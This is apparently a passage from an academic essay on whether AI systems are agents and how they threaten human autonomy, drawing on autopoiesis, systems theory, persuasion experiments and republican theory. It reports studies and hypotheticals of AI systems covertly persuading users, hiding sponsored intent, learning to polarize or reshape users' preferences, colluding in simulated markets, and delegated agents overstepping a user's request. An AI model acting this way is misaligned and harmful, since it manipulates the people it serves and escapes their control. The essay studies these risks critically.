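Present AI systems appear to fail this test. Engineers train a language model, factories make its chips, and technicians replace the ones that break. *Transforming Agency* (2024), by Barandiaran (who co-wrote the 2009 account of agency) and Almendros, concludes that a language model lacks individuality because its own activity neither produces it nor directly affects it. The paper adds that the model does not generate its own goals or norms and is only partly the source of its interaction with the world.

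*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that things are good or bad for an organism depending on whether they help it stay alive, while language models cannot evaluate their own outputs without an external signal. People also use external signals to check their work, so the more telling difference is that an organism's needs determine which signals matter to it, whereas a company decides this for a language model.

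*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) considers the argument that a language model cannot be alive because it relies on machines and code that it does not make, and replies that self-replication never required building oneself from scratch. Organisms depend on outside help too. People, for example, cannot make vitamin C. But a person turns food into new tissue, whereas a model that copied its weights to another computer would not have built or repaired any part of either machine. For Maturana and Varela, copying would not show that the model was alive anyway, since they deny that reproduction belongs in the definition of a living system, and requiring it would exclude most mules because they are sterile.

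*OpenLife* (2026) proposes the weaker condition that an agent contribute to its own continued existence through its own activity. A software agent that earned money and used it to rent its own server would meet this condition without producing any of its own components. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes a similar range of opinion about machine autonomy, from theorists who tie it to metabolism to those who accept a closed loop of sensing and acting that keeps a system within viable limits.

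Theorists also disagree about how much the material matters. Maturana and Varela held that many kinds of component could realize the same organization. *Autopoiesis* (1974), which Varela wrote with Maturana and Ricardo Uribe, describes a computer simulation that they took to satisfy the conditions for autopoiesis in a minimal case. Bich and Arnellos emphasize materials in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology* and argue that autopoietic systems are intrinsically unstable. A cell falls apart when it stops working, whereas a language model can be stored on a disk for years and run again unchanged.

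By the autopoietic test, only the accountant counts as an individual in her conversations with the assistant. This is a good reason not to think of the assistant as the same kind of party as her, but it doesn't make what AI systems do any less worrying, because the video service's planner also fails the test and would still push its users' tastes towards the extreme.

### Communication without minds

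The management theorist Stafford Beer, in his preface to *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, claimed that any cohesive social institution is autopoietic. His examples included firms, universities, hospitals and whole countries, which survive even when their appearance and apparent purpose change completely. He thought this explained why people find it so hard to reform themselves, since their families insist that they are still their old selves. As Beer acknowledged, Maturana and Varela were less sure that societies qualified. One difficulty is that a firm does not produce its employees the way a cell produces its proteins.

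The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided this difficulty in the 1980s by changing what counts as a component. In his theory, a social system consists of communications, each of which responds to earlier ones and prompts later ones. For example, an invoice leads to a payment or a reminder. People's bodies and minds belong to the system's environment, not to the system itself, and the system depends on them much as a cell depends on nutrients.

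Luhmann held that a communication combines information, an utterance and an understanding. Suppose the accountant's husband tells her at dinner that her manager rang. The information is that the manager rang, and the utterance is her husband's choice to mention it then, in a worried voice. The communication is complete when she understands that he is telling her something, even if she mistakes his worry for reproach. Her thoughts enter the conversation only if she expresses them, and he may then misunderstand them. Similarly, her employer will process her resignation letter as written, even if she had mixed feelings when she signed it.

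Luhmann's theory leaves people out of society. He thought this gave them more freedom, because a society that does not contain people cannot fix what they think. But autonomy also requires that people be able to act on their reasons, and the theory has little to offer a person whom nobody will listen to, because in it thoughts count only once someone communicates them.

The Italian sociologist Elena Esposito, who studied under Luhmann, applied his theory to algorithms. In her 2022 book *Artificial Communication*, she argues that algorithms can now take part in communication, and that doing so does not require intelligence. If a communication depends on how the receiver understands it, and nobody has direct access to anyone else's thoughts, a communication partner need not have thoughts. But it must provide something the receiver could not have produced alone. A child who talks to a doll gets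 back only what the child puts into it. A search engine can provide more, because it ranks pages partly by links that many people made for their own reasons.

On Esposito's view, the accountant communicated with the assistant whether or not it understood her. Its replies drew on many other people's choices, and she took the replies as answers to her questions. This view explains why the exchange could affect her as a conversation does better than the comparison with a market can. It also gives the AI system a part in her decision without making it an agent.

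But understanding an utterance usually involves attributing it to someone who could have said something else. The accountant could attribute a misleading reply to the program, the company or the strangers whose writing it was trained on, and her choice would determine whom she complained to, if anyone. Esposito's account also cannot distinguish the planner from the ranker, since viewers receive the same items from both.

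### Markov blankets

Some researchers want a boundary that they can calculate. They often use the Markov blanket, a statistical idea that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in the 1980s. An analyst divides the variables under study into inside states μ, outside states η and the remaining states b. The states b form a Markov blanket if the inside and the outside are statistically independent given b:

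p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) × p(η | b).

In other words, for someone who knows the state of the blanket, learning about the inside gives no further information about the outside.

We can illustrate this with one evening of the accountant's conversation, using invented probabilities. The outside is her mood, which is equally likely to be bad or good. The blanket is her message, which is a complaint with probability 0.8 if her mood is bad and 0.2 if it is good. The inside is the program's computation, recorded only as whether it selects an encouraging reply, which it does with probability 0.9 after a complaint and 0.3 otherwise.

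Someone who learns only that the reply was encouraging should raise the probability that her mood was bad from 0.5 to 0.65. Someone who has read her complaint will already put it at 0.8, and learning that the reply was encouraging doesn't change that. The formula gives the same result. After a complaint, the probability of a bad mood together with an encouraging reply is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have built a general theory of living things around such boundaries. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, summarize its central idea that agents maintain themselves by acting and perceiving in ways that minimize surprise. They also report two criticisms. Many real systems have porous or short-lived boundaries with a lot of material passing through them, so it is unclear whether a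 blanket can identify every object. A system may also behave as if it were drawing inferences about the outside world when nothing inside it is doing so.

A more basic objection is that the blanket depends on which variables the analyst lists. Suppose the assistant also keeps a note of how the accountant seemed the evening before, and the note matches tonight's mood with probability 0.9. After a complaint, the program chooses an encouraging reply with probability 0.9 if the note records a bad mood and 0.5 if it records a good one. If the analyst lists only the message, an encouraging reply now raises the probability of a bad mood from 0.8 to about 0.86, so the message alone is no longer a blanket, although the message and the note together are.

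The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had discussed this problem in general terms in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). In his example, a scientist releases a pendulum at 30 degrees and records its angle every quarter of a second. It is at 10 degrees after the first quarter-second and at 24 degrees on the other side after the next. But if the scientist releases it from rest at 10 degrees, it is at 3 degrees a quarter of a second later. The angle alone therefore does not determine what the pendulum does next, but the angle and velocity together do. Ashby concludes that a system is a list of variables, and that scientists often have to change the list until they can make definite predictions.

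The data would reveal the missing note, so the list is not up to the analyst alone. But the data would not show which side of the blanket is the agent. The formula stays the same if we swap μ and η, so the message encloses the accountant just as much as it encloses the program. The accountant and the program together also have a blanket, made up of whatever passes between the pair and everybody else, but whether a person and a tool can form one agent is a separate question. An analyst can use Markov blankets to check a proposed boundary, but needs another criterion, such as the causal test or autopoiesis, to decide whether it encloses an agent.

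### Systems of many AI agents

Developers increasingly give a task to several software agents that divide the work among themselves. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) argue that people who study each model separately will underestimate such a system's capabilities and risks. They adapt Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent to define functional agency, which a system has if it acts towards an objective, represents how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapts when that relation changes. They rank a language model below a self-driving car in how it represents outcomes, because the model works from correlations between prompts and responses while the car predicts the effects of its steering.

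Miehling and colleagues claim that a system can have more functional agency than any of its parts. This would be an example of emergence, in which a whole has a property that its parts lack. They suggest that causal reasoning and metacognition, the ability to monitor and correct one's own reasoning, can also emerge in the system as a whole.

Miehling and colleagues offer mostly analogies as evidence. Infants form the concept of roundness by combining sight, touch and movement, so software agents with several kinds of input might also form better concepts. According to one theory in neuroscience, brains learn about causes by reducing prediction errors, and agents that run experiments might do the same. People in groups adjust their confidence after learning how confident others are, so agents that told one another how uncertain they were might catch more mistakes. Miehling and colleagues acknowledge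 that designers would have to build in the properties these abilities depend on. The analogies are good reasons to run experiments, but the paper does not report any that compare a system with its separate parts.

In their most concrete example, one agent breaks a user's task into pieces and assigns a subgoal to another. Each agent can choose only the means to a goal it has received, yet together they have set a goal for one of themselves. The longer the chain of subgoals, the less the user's request constrains the later ones. If each handover had a 95% chance of preserving the user's intention (an invented figure), ten handovers would have only about a 60% chance of preserving it. The accountant might ask for a list of teacher-training courses and find that, several handovers later, an agent has written to her old university for her records.

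It is debatable whether anything has emerged in the two-agent case, since the first agent could presumably have set the same subgoal for itself. In practice, it may be impossible to trace how the request led to the result from any single agent's record.

Gardner and Baulin question whether researchers should organize the field around agents. They call most current software agents "agentic", meaning that the software gives an impression of autonomous, goal-directed behaviour. They reserve "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which at present arguably include only organisms. They would rather look for intelligence in the dynamics of whole systems. Fish in a school and ants in a colony follow simple local rules, but together solve problems that no single fish or ant could.

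They built a graph of 98 concepts from the research literature, linked wherever their sources linked them, and measured each concept's influence with PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. They found that criticism of human-centred ideas of intelligence was highly influential and concluded that the agent paradigm is in a "structural crisis". But they also describe language-model agents as the graph's centre of gravity, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. In any case, counting links between concepts cannot show whether intelligence belongs to agents or to systems. They also change their definition of "agential", which later in the paper covers any system whose intelligence is emergent and distributed. A swarm of tiny self-propelled motors might fit the later definition, but it would not produce or maintain itself.

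Experiments on groups of language models are better evidence for properties at the system level. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, cite one in which interacting models developed shared conventions and strong collective biases, even though the individual models were unbiased. In another experiment, agents competing in a simulated market divided it between them without explicit instructions to collude.

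Lee and colleagues nevertheless keep individual agents at the centre. They define a society of AI agents by four properties. Its members have their own objectives, live under shared rules, act autonomously, and interact in large numbers over a sustained period. A user may give an agent a high-level goal, but the agents must remain "the primary locus of decision-making". Several familiar systems fall short:

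| System | What it lacks |
|---|---|
| Planner, executor and reviewer agents writing one program | Objectives of their own, so the whole team is the smallest independent unit |
| Agents dealing with one another across the open internet | Shared rules and a way of settling disputes |
| Trading algorithms that carry out fixed strategies | Autonomy, so they form a society of the firms that operate them |
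| Two or three agents negotiating prices | Scale |
| Chatbots that serve billions of users | Lasting relationships with one another |

They think no existing system fully has all four properties. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, comes closest on scale, but its public record does not show how much users steer what their agents post.

Lee and colleagues and Miehling and colleagues would both study the programming team as a whole. In a market, however, Lee and colleagues need the individual model to explain the collective result, because collusion requires members that can pursue separate interests. It is hard to find out where the decisions are made. A firm that writes a fixed trading strategy clearly makes the decisions itself. If a program learned its own strategy from past profits, the firm chose the objective and the program chose the means, much as the self-driving car in Prunkl's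 example learned to tailgate.

To apply the causal test, experimenters could make collusion unprofitable while leaving the agents' instructions unchanged. If the agents had a chance to learn of the change and then altered their prices, at least some of the decisions would be theirs. If prices changed only when the firms rewrote the instructions, the market would be a society of firms.

The distinction could matter to the accountant if she lets a software agent negotiate her starting pay with agents acting for several private schools. Her agent might serve her faithfully and still get a poor offer, because the agents on that platform had settled into a convention of low pay that nobody had chosen. She would not find the cause by examining her own agent. Lee and colleagues therefore want safety researchers to study the institutions in which agents operate as well as the agents. They cite an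 experiment on simulated markets in which collusion between agents fell only when the rules against it were strictly enforced.

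## Threats to autonomy from a separate agent

If the accountant's assistant is a separate agent involved in her decision, it can interfere with her autonomy much as another person could. It could manipulate her, or she could come to depend on it so heavily that it, or the company behind it, gained power over her. She could also let it make choices that she needed to make herself.

In *Agency in the Age of AI*, Swarup (2025) imagines an adversary who wants to reduce a person's agency, and lists six ways the adversary could attack it. The thought experiment relies on the philosopher Michael Bratman's planning theory, in which an agent has beliefs about the world and desires for how it should be, selects a goal from those desires, and forms partial plans for reaching it. The table pairs the six attacks with invented examples.

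| Attack | How it might look for the accountant |
|---|---|
| Stop her actions from succeeding | A filter deletes her application to a training course |
| Disrupt her planning | The assistant leaves out that courses start in September, so she resigns eight months too early |
| Influence her desires and choice of goal | Weeks of slanted replies make her want to leave when she had wanted to settle the quarrel |
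| Persuade her that her desires are unachievable | The assistant tells her that schools don't hire people of her age |
| Damage her ability to form true beliefs | It mixes false claims with true ones until she cannot tell them apart |
| Leave her with only bad options | Her firm and the local schools all cut jobs |

In Prunkl's terms, a lost application damages her agency, and a planted wish damages her authenticity. Swarup adds that the same damage can happen without an adversary. Someone might pay for a programming course and find at the end that AI tools have cut the demand for programmers. They then have only bad options, although nobody set out to limit their choices. Deliberate attacks used to require far more power than the victim had, which made them impractical against whole populations. Software that writes customized messages in bulk has removed much of that obstacle.

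### Manipulation as hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision-making by targeting and exploiting its vulnerabilities. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to understand what was affecting the decision. Persuasion offers reasons that people can evaluate, and coercion removes every acceptable option except one, but in both cases people usually know what is happening. Deception is one method of manipulation, but others, such as playing on guilt, do not require a false belief.

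One of their examples is a psychiatrist's advertisement, which manipulates nobody if it appears on a health website with a telephone number, but would be manipulative if software showed it to people it classified as depressed, at the times of day when they felt worst. Similarly, the accountant's assistant was using persuasion if it set out the case for resigning and she weighed it. If the company had learned that she was most suggestible late at night after a quarrel, and had the assistant mention its recruitment site then, that would be manipulation even if everything the assistant said was true.

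On this account, manipulation harms autonomy by leading people to pursue ends they have not chosen, or to act for reasons not their own. Susser and colleagues think even benevolent manipulation is harmful, because it damages how the person decides. For example, somebody whose lifelong bad habit vanished overnight would be glad, but might also be confused and suspicious about the cause.

Klenk and Hancock (2019) object in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy has to show it empirically. They have a point about autonomy over a whole life, since a reader tricked into buying one novel can still govern herself. But her purchase could still be inauthentic, and a series of such purchases might matter. Relevant evidence would include whether people notice the steering and whether they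 stand by their choices after learning of it.

### An experiment with sponsored books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied 2,012 frequent readers of e-books. Each chose a book to receive from a real catalogue, in which the researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the titles as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page that moved sponsored books up the results. Others talked to one of five language models. In one version, the model listed sponsored books first and described them neutrally, while in the others it had instructions to persuade.

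| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with model told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were promoted, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Fewer than a quarter of the people the model openly tried to persuade reported any bias, though those who did usually named the right books. Hiding the intent made the model less persuasive, so a company that wanted to avoid detection would lose some sales.

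The warning lowered the rate by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. This poses a problem for the account of manipulation as hidden influence, in which Susser and colleagues argue that once people know about an influence, it becomes a regular part of how they decide. The warned readers knew that the chatbot would promote some books, and more than half chose one anyway. The chatbot may have given them good reasons. Or a general warning may not be enough to help people discount a particular pitch. Susser and colleagues say that people would also need to know who is manipulating them, by what strategy and why.

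After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept it, with no significant differences between versions. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three versions with persuasion, or very roughly one in seven of those who had kept it, and by a non-significant 1.2 points on the search page. Most people who had wanted their book therefore still wanted it when they knew its history, which is roughly what Christman's test requires. This supports Klenk and Hancock for choosing a book, but people may be less forgiving when they learn what influenced their choice of career.

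### Whether a manipulator needs intentions

Salvi and colleagues' models followed instructions, so the intention to steer readers was the researchers'. A system that finds a manipulative strategy through training is harder to classify, because the word "intentionally" in the definition seems to exclude it unless we attribute intentions to software. Yet if certain replies kept the accountant unhappy enough to return each evening, she would understand her own motives just as poorly whether a marketing manager or a training procedure had selected those replies.

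Dropping intention would make the definition too broad, since six weeks of grey weather might also have deepened her gloom without her noticing. Crook proposes an intermediate definition in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, under which a system is adversarial towards a person if it behaves as if maximizing a measure whose value depends on the person acting against their higher-order goals, meaning the goals they choose and revise on reflection. The system need not represent those goals, and its makers need not have meant any harm. Weather is not adversarial because it would not change if gloom stopped keeping people indoors.

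Under this definition, a program can be adversarial towards one person but not another. Suppose two people watch three hours of recommended videos every night. One is retired and enjoys them, while the other had meant to spend the evenings writing a novel. The program has the same measure of success for both, but it is adversarial only towards the would-be novelist. Testing the program alone wouldn't reveal this, so a company would also have to ask people what they want from their evenings.

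Some training objectives reward a system for changing what people want, as the video service's planner illustrated. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) points out, citing work by Krueger and others, that even a program trained only to predict may improve its score by shifting users' interests instead of learning to predict them better. Suppose a news app has to guess whether a reader will click on politics or sport. If she picks politics 60 per cent of the time, always guessing politics is right 60 per cent of the time. If the app's selection of stories gradually made her pick politics 90 per cent of the time, the same guess would be right 90 per cent of the time, even though the program had learned nothing more about her. A company that ran several versions for six months and kept the most accurate would tend to keep one that made its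 readers predictable. Scoring each version only on readers it had never influenced would remove this advantage.

Evans and Kasirzadeh, whose 2023 paper Crook cites, found a similar effect in a simulated recommender of political content. It learned by trial and error to polarize simulated users early on, because this made its later recommendations succeed more consistently. The researchers had built the users' tendency to polarize into the simulation, so the result shows how a learning system can exploit that tendency but doesn't establish how common it is in people. Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022 that designers estimate how a recommender would shift people's preferences before releasing it, and penalize shifts outside a range they consider safe. In their simulations, this prevented manipulative behaviour while keeping users engaged. Someone still has to decide which shifts are safe,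 and "no change" is a poor standard because tastes also change without a recommender.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Most of the worry about AI manipulation assumes that language models are good at changing minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by comparing AI systems with people who had a record of persuading others well. Across four preregistered experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation in which an AI system or a person argued for it. These conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something neutral. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

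| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement against the comparison group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The human debaters picked the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Even so, none of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders exceeded the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various human groups.

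The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and across conditions that number was closely correlated with how far people's views shifted. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar imbalance, with a median of 614 words from the chatbot to 68 from the participant. Those chatbots were more persuasive on immigration than a short video of a human advocate, but the comparison favoured them because a video cannot answer questions.

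Participants could read every argument, so in one sense nothing was hidden, but whether this was manipulation also depends on why more claims persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues list three possible reasons, which their data do not distinguish. Each claim might add a little weight, a longer list might be more likely to contain an argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people might treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. In the first two cases participants were mostly responding to reasons, while in the third they were relying on a mental shortcut that a persuader can exploit without their noticing. An experiment could separate this shortcut from the other two explanations by adding plainly irrelevant claims to the list.

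The findings on accuracy suggest that persuasion can threaten autonomy even when the persuader is open about its purpose. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt it had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05), and true and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People who cannot tell good reasons from bad ones have limited control over what they come to believe.

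The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. One conversation with a chatbot is therefore unlikely to change anyone's politics much in the long run. Nobody yet knows whether thirty conversations, such as the accountant might have had, would sustain or increase the effect.

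Changing someone's attitude also differs from changing their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that these need not coincide with effects on attitudes. In their own fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person over the comparison group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised them by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. Even an influence that lasted one evening could matter to the accountant if she handed in her letter that evening.

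### Domination

A company that never slanted a reply could still threaten the accountant's autonomy. Political theorists in the republican tradition, which goes back to Rome, include Philip Pettit and Quentin Skinner. They hold that people are unfree if somebody else has the power to interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never uses it. Their standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he pleases. The slave can do so only while the master remains well disposed towards him, so he has reason to keep the master happy.

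The company behind the assistant could at any time raise its price, change its manner or make it recommend some careers over others. How much power this gives the company depends largely on how easily she can leave. Early on, she could have closed the window and lost nothing. By the sixth week, the assistant might hold the only full account of her plans, and later it might also manage her applications. Leaving would then be harder for her, even if the company had behaved perfectly throughout. Experiments like Salvi and colleagues' cannot detect this threat because they measure only actual interference. An investigator would have to find out what the company can do, whether users can object, and who could stop it.

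Hackenburg and colleagues describe such a power, though not in republican terms. Even if rival campaigns all had access to the best models, the companies that supply those models could tilt the contest by deciding which positions the models will argue for. A campaign whose position the models refused to defend would have to rely on human canvassers, who moved opinion 5.9 points less than AI in the experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues also see a possible benefit, since cheap and skilled advocacy could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. On the republican view, the activists would still be in a weak position if one firm could withdraw that help whenever it liked.

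It is less clear that an AI system can dominate anybody by itself. Interfering at will seems to require having a will, and a system whose owner can alter it or switch it off exercises power on the owner's behalf. A river that could flood a village does not dominate the villagers, however much they fear it. But unlike a river, a program that pursues a goal may respond to attempts to get round it. If users began logging off earlier, a planner that maximized their attention would look for another way to keep them online.

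Chan and colleagues also reject the view that developers fully control what their systems do. When developers specify a goal and leave the means open, the system may reach it in ways they neither foresaw nor wanted. If an owner could not reliably correct a system that made important decisions about people, those people would be subject to a power that no one controlled. They might have less recourse than the slave, who can at least appeal to his master. It seems best to say that the owner dominates these people for as long as the owner can change the system, and that they are worse off once the owner loses this ability, whether or not "domination" is still the right word.

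### Delegation

Delegation can threaten autonomy even when the AI system does exactly what the person asked. Chan and colleagues compare delegation to the principal-agent relation in economics, in which a principal gives an agent a task without specifying how to do it. A researcher who writes a literature review with a search engine chooses the queries, decides which papers matter and reads them. With a more agentic system, the researcher supplies the topic and the system does the rest. The researcher no longer has to decide which papers are relevant, and may no longer be able to do so.

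Suppose the accountant asks a software agent to find an affordable teacher-training course within forty minutes of her home. It examines sixty courses and lists three, and she chooses one and does well. The software has served the goal she gave it. But one of the courses it left out, an hour away, trains people to teach deaf children. Had she seen it, she might have discovered that she cared more about that work than about a short journey. Her instructions could express only what she already knew she wanted, and people often find out what they value by looking through the alternatives.

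Susser and colleagues quote the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture and pictures, even though a decorator might choose better, because he wants them to reflect his own taste. He feels this more strongly about "what career to follow, where to work, how to live". This helps explain why the accountant could let software move her pension between funds with little loss of autonomy, since hardly anyone expresses or discovers who they are by choosing an index fund.

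Not everyone shares Scanlon's preference. Some people gladly leave large decisions to a parent or a religious adviser, and on a relational view their lives may still be their own. Deciding to delegate is also an exercise of autonomy if the person understands what they are handing over and can take it back. Those conditions are less likely to hold if delegation becomes automatic. Swarup counts uncritically accepting a system's advice as damage to a person's planning, and gradually surrendering decisions to AI as an extreme form of losing control over one's goals. In a 2016 study by Robinette and others, cited by Chan and colleagues, people in an emergency followed a robot into further danger, apparently because they assumed that capable designers stood behind it. That study concerns only a few minutes of excessive trust. Showing that people lose authorship of their lives would require evidence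 from people who delegate for years.

The accountant could keep more authorship of the decision by telling the software to list the options it had rejected and why, or to consult her before ruling any out. Either would take up some of the time she had hoped to save.

### Too little agency or too much

Crook traces some of these harms to the mixture of agent-like properties in modern AI systems, which he calls their agential profile. People recognize other agents largely without thinking, from signs such as a body, self-started movement, visible goals and persistence over time, so a runner who meets a growling dog slows down. But an agent is also hard to deal with because of hidden properties, such as how quickly it learns, how flexibly it behaves and how well its parts work together towards a goal. A video recommender has many of these hidden properties but few of the visible signs, so people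 use it without the caution they would show the dog.

Crook thinks the profile helps to explain a harm if four conditions hold. The person must be harmed by acting against their higher-order goals, and the system must be adversarial towards them. The harm would also have to be absent or milder if the system lacked its agent-like abilities, and likewise if the person recognized it as an agent. He applies this to people who watch far more online video than they would like, citing a study by Hasan and others that linked recommender systems to excessive viewing. He admits that the last condition is the most contentious. His evidence for it, which he calls merely suggestive, is that people respond differently to a system depending on how researchers describe it.

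In *The Limits of Artificial Agency* (2026), the abstract of a conference keynote, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson writes that ordinary users are giving passwords and credit cards to software that "no one has validated", to the horror of people experienced in building such software. She treats legal and moral agency as separate from agency itself, so showing that a program can pursue goals would not settle whether it can have duties or be held responsible for a loss. In 2017 she and two co-authors argued against legal personhood for AI systems, partly because such "persons" would be hard to hold accountable.

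These positions conflict less than they seem to. Crook accepts that people overestimate the agency of AI systems in some contexts and underestimate it in others. A recommender shows few signs of agency, whereas a chat assistant answers in the first person and seems to sympathize. The accountant treated her assistant as an agent, but she took it for a loyal acquaintance when it might have been a product trained to hold her attention. Crook tentatively suggests that a clear notice saying a system is partly agential might make people more careful. The accountant would have learned little from such a notice. She would have needed to know what the system had learned to pursue, and Salvi and colleagues' results with warned readers suggest that even this might not have been enough.

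Bryson's emphasis on validating systems is the more promising protection against manipulation because it does not rely on each user staying alert. But the people who validate a system have to ask what it would do if circumstances changed, and for that they need to take its goal-directedness as seriously as Crook does. Chan and colleagues combine the two concerns. They agree with critics that talk of AI agency can hide human responsibility, and they compare developers to employers, who can be liable for harm done by the people they hire. But they reject the claim that AI agency is a myth, because people who think it impossible will not recognize when they are giving up their own agency to machines.

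The individual model is most useful when an investigator can find something in the system that explains its influence. In the bookshop experiment, anyone who read the model's instructions would have found the motive to persuade and, in one version, an order to conceal it. Removing the instruction to persuade would have cut the share of sponsored choices from about 61 per cent to about 27. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise removed the AI's lead by limiting the length and speed of its messages. Both changes apply to a single identifiable system and do not require users to become better judges of what they read.

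Those experiments also gave the AI a side to argue for, but the accountant's assistant may not have had one. Its replies and her complaints may only have reinforced each other. In that case, an investigator could read every instruction and message and find no hidden aim, even though after six weeks she wanted something that neither she nor the assistant had proposed on the first evening.

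## Threats to autonomy from a process that nobody directs

The accountant could have lost some of her autonomy even if no person or program was steering her. The way the parts of a process fit together can leave people without good options, or give them a wish that they would reject if they knew its history. This can happen even when every part works as its makers intended.

Suppose a firm uses software to estimate how likely each employee is to leave. One employee has begun to log off earlier and has stopped applying for internal courses, so her score goes up. Her manager wants a stable team for a two-year project and chooses someone else. She sees the best work going to her colleagues, becomes unhappier and logs off earlier still, and her score rises again. Nobody intends to push her out, since the vendor only wants accurate scores and the manager only wants a reliable team.

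### A person as a set of data

The French philosopher Gilles Deleuze anticipated this sort of treatment in a 1990 essay on what he called societies of control. The schools and prisons that Foucault described had dealt with whole persons, but Deleuze thought that institutions were beginning to handle people as "dividuals", who can be divided into separate pieces of data. He took an example from his collaborator Félix Guattari, who imagined a city where residents open the barriers to their street or building with an electronic card. The card might not work on some days or between certain hours. A computer needs only a few facts about the card, so no guard forms an opinion of the cardholder. The accountant's score similarly depends on her log-off times and course applications, and leaves out the quarrel and her old idea of teaching.

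In 2013 the Belgian scholars Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns gave a fuller account of this kind of power, which they called algorithmic governmentality. Organizations collect the traces that people leave behind, mostly without meaning to. Software searches the traces for correlations, without any hypothesis about why they hold. The organizations use the resulting profiles to anticipate what people will do and to change their surroundings beforehand. For example, an employer might profile employees who log off earlier and stop applying for courses as likely to leave within a year.

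Nobody needs to hear what the accountant thinks she is doing at any stage. A law is addressed to a person who can understand it, break it and defend herself in court, whereas a profile only changes which projects reach her. Rouvroy and Berns fear that people will lose the occasions when they have to explain and judge themselves, which they see as part of how a person becomes a subject at all.

Markelj and Celis Bueno (2025), in *Vectoral Agents*, point out that older institutions such as courts, elections and payrolls still attribute outcomes to the free decisions of individuals, while algorithms sort the same people as data points. They want critics to study both kinds of power together. What somebody sees in a feed depends on her past clicks, other users' data and the work of content moderators, but the platform addresses her as a user in full control. The accountant could be in the same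 position. Her score helped determine which work she got, but the firm's records will show that she resigned voluntarily.

Markelj and Celis Bueno add that these machine-made identities keep changing. Parents who give their child a pink or a blue toy assign a gender once, whereas a platform keeps adjusting the statistical distribution it uses to guess a user's gender. This makes a profile harder to dispute than an ordinary label, because the software may have replaced it by the time someone objects.

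Some of this is old, since insurers have priced people by group for centuries. But a smoker who pays more for life insurance knows which group she is in and could leave it, while the accountant does not know that logging off at five has put her in a group. The theory also fits the accountant's score much better than it fits her AI assistant, which asked for her reasons every evening. If the assistant changed her judgement, it did so through her own reflection, whereas a profile can affect her without it.

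### Nudges that adjust themselves

A nudge changes what people tend to choose without changing their options. The standard example is a pension scheme that enrols employees unless they opt out. In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the word "hypernudge" for nudges that software keeps adjusting with data. A paper form with a box already ticked is the same for every employee until someone reprints it. A pension app can change the wording and timing for each employee after every click, report the results to the company, and revise everyone's screens based on what worked across the whole population.

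A hypernudge is a borderline case of a process that nobody directs. The pension company aims to enrol people, but nobody there has to choose the sentence that the accountant sees or know why it worked on her.

*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) sets out a dilemma about help from AI. People who refuse it may lose agency because modern life is too complicated for them to act in effectively, while those who accept it may lose autonomy as the priorities guiding their lives come less and less from themselves. Koralus calls the second outcome "autocomplete for life", and fears that nudging by large AI systems would become a soft totalitarianism, even if each nudge served someone's welfare.

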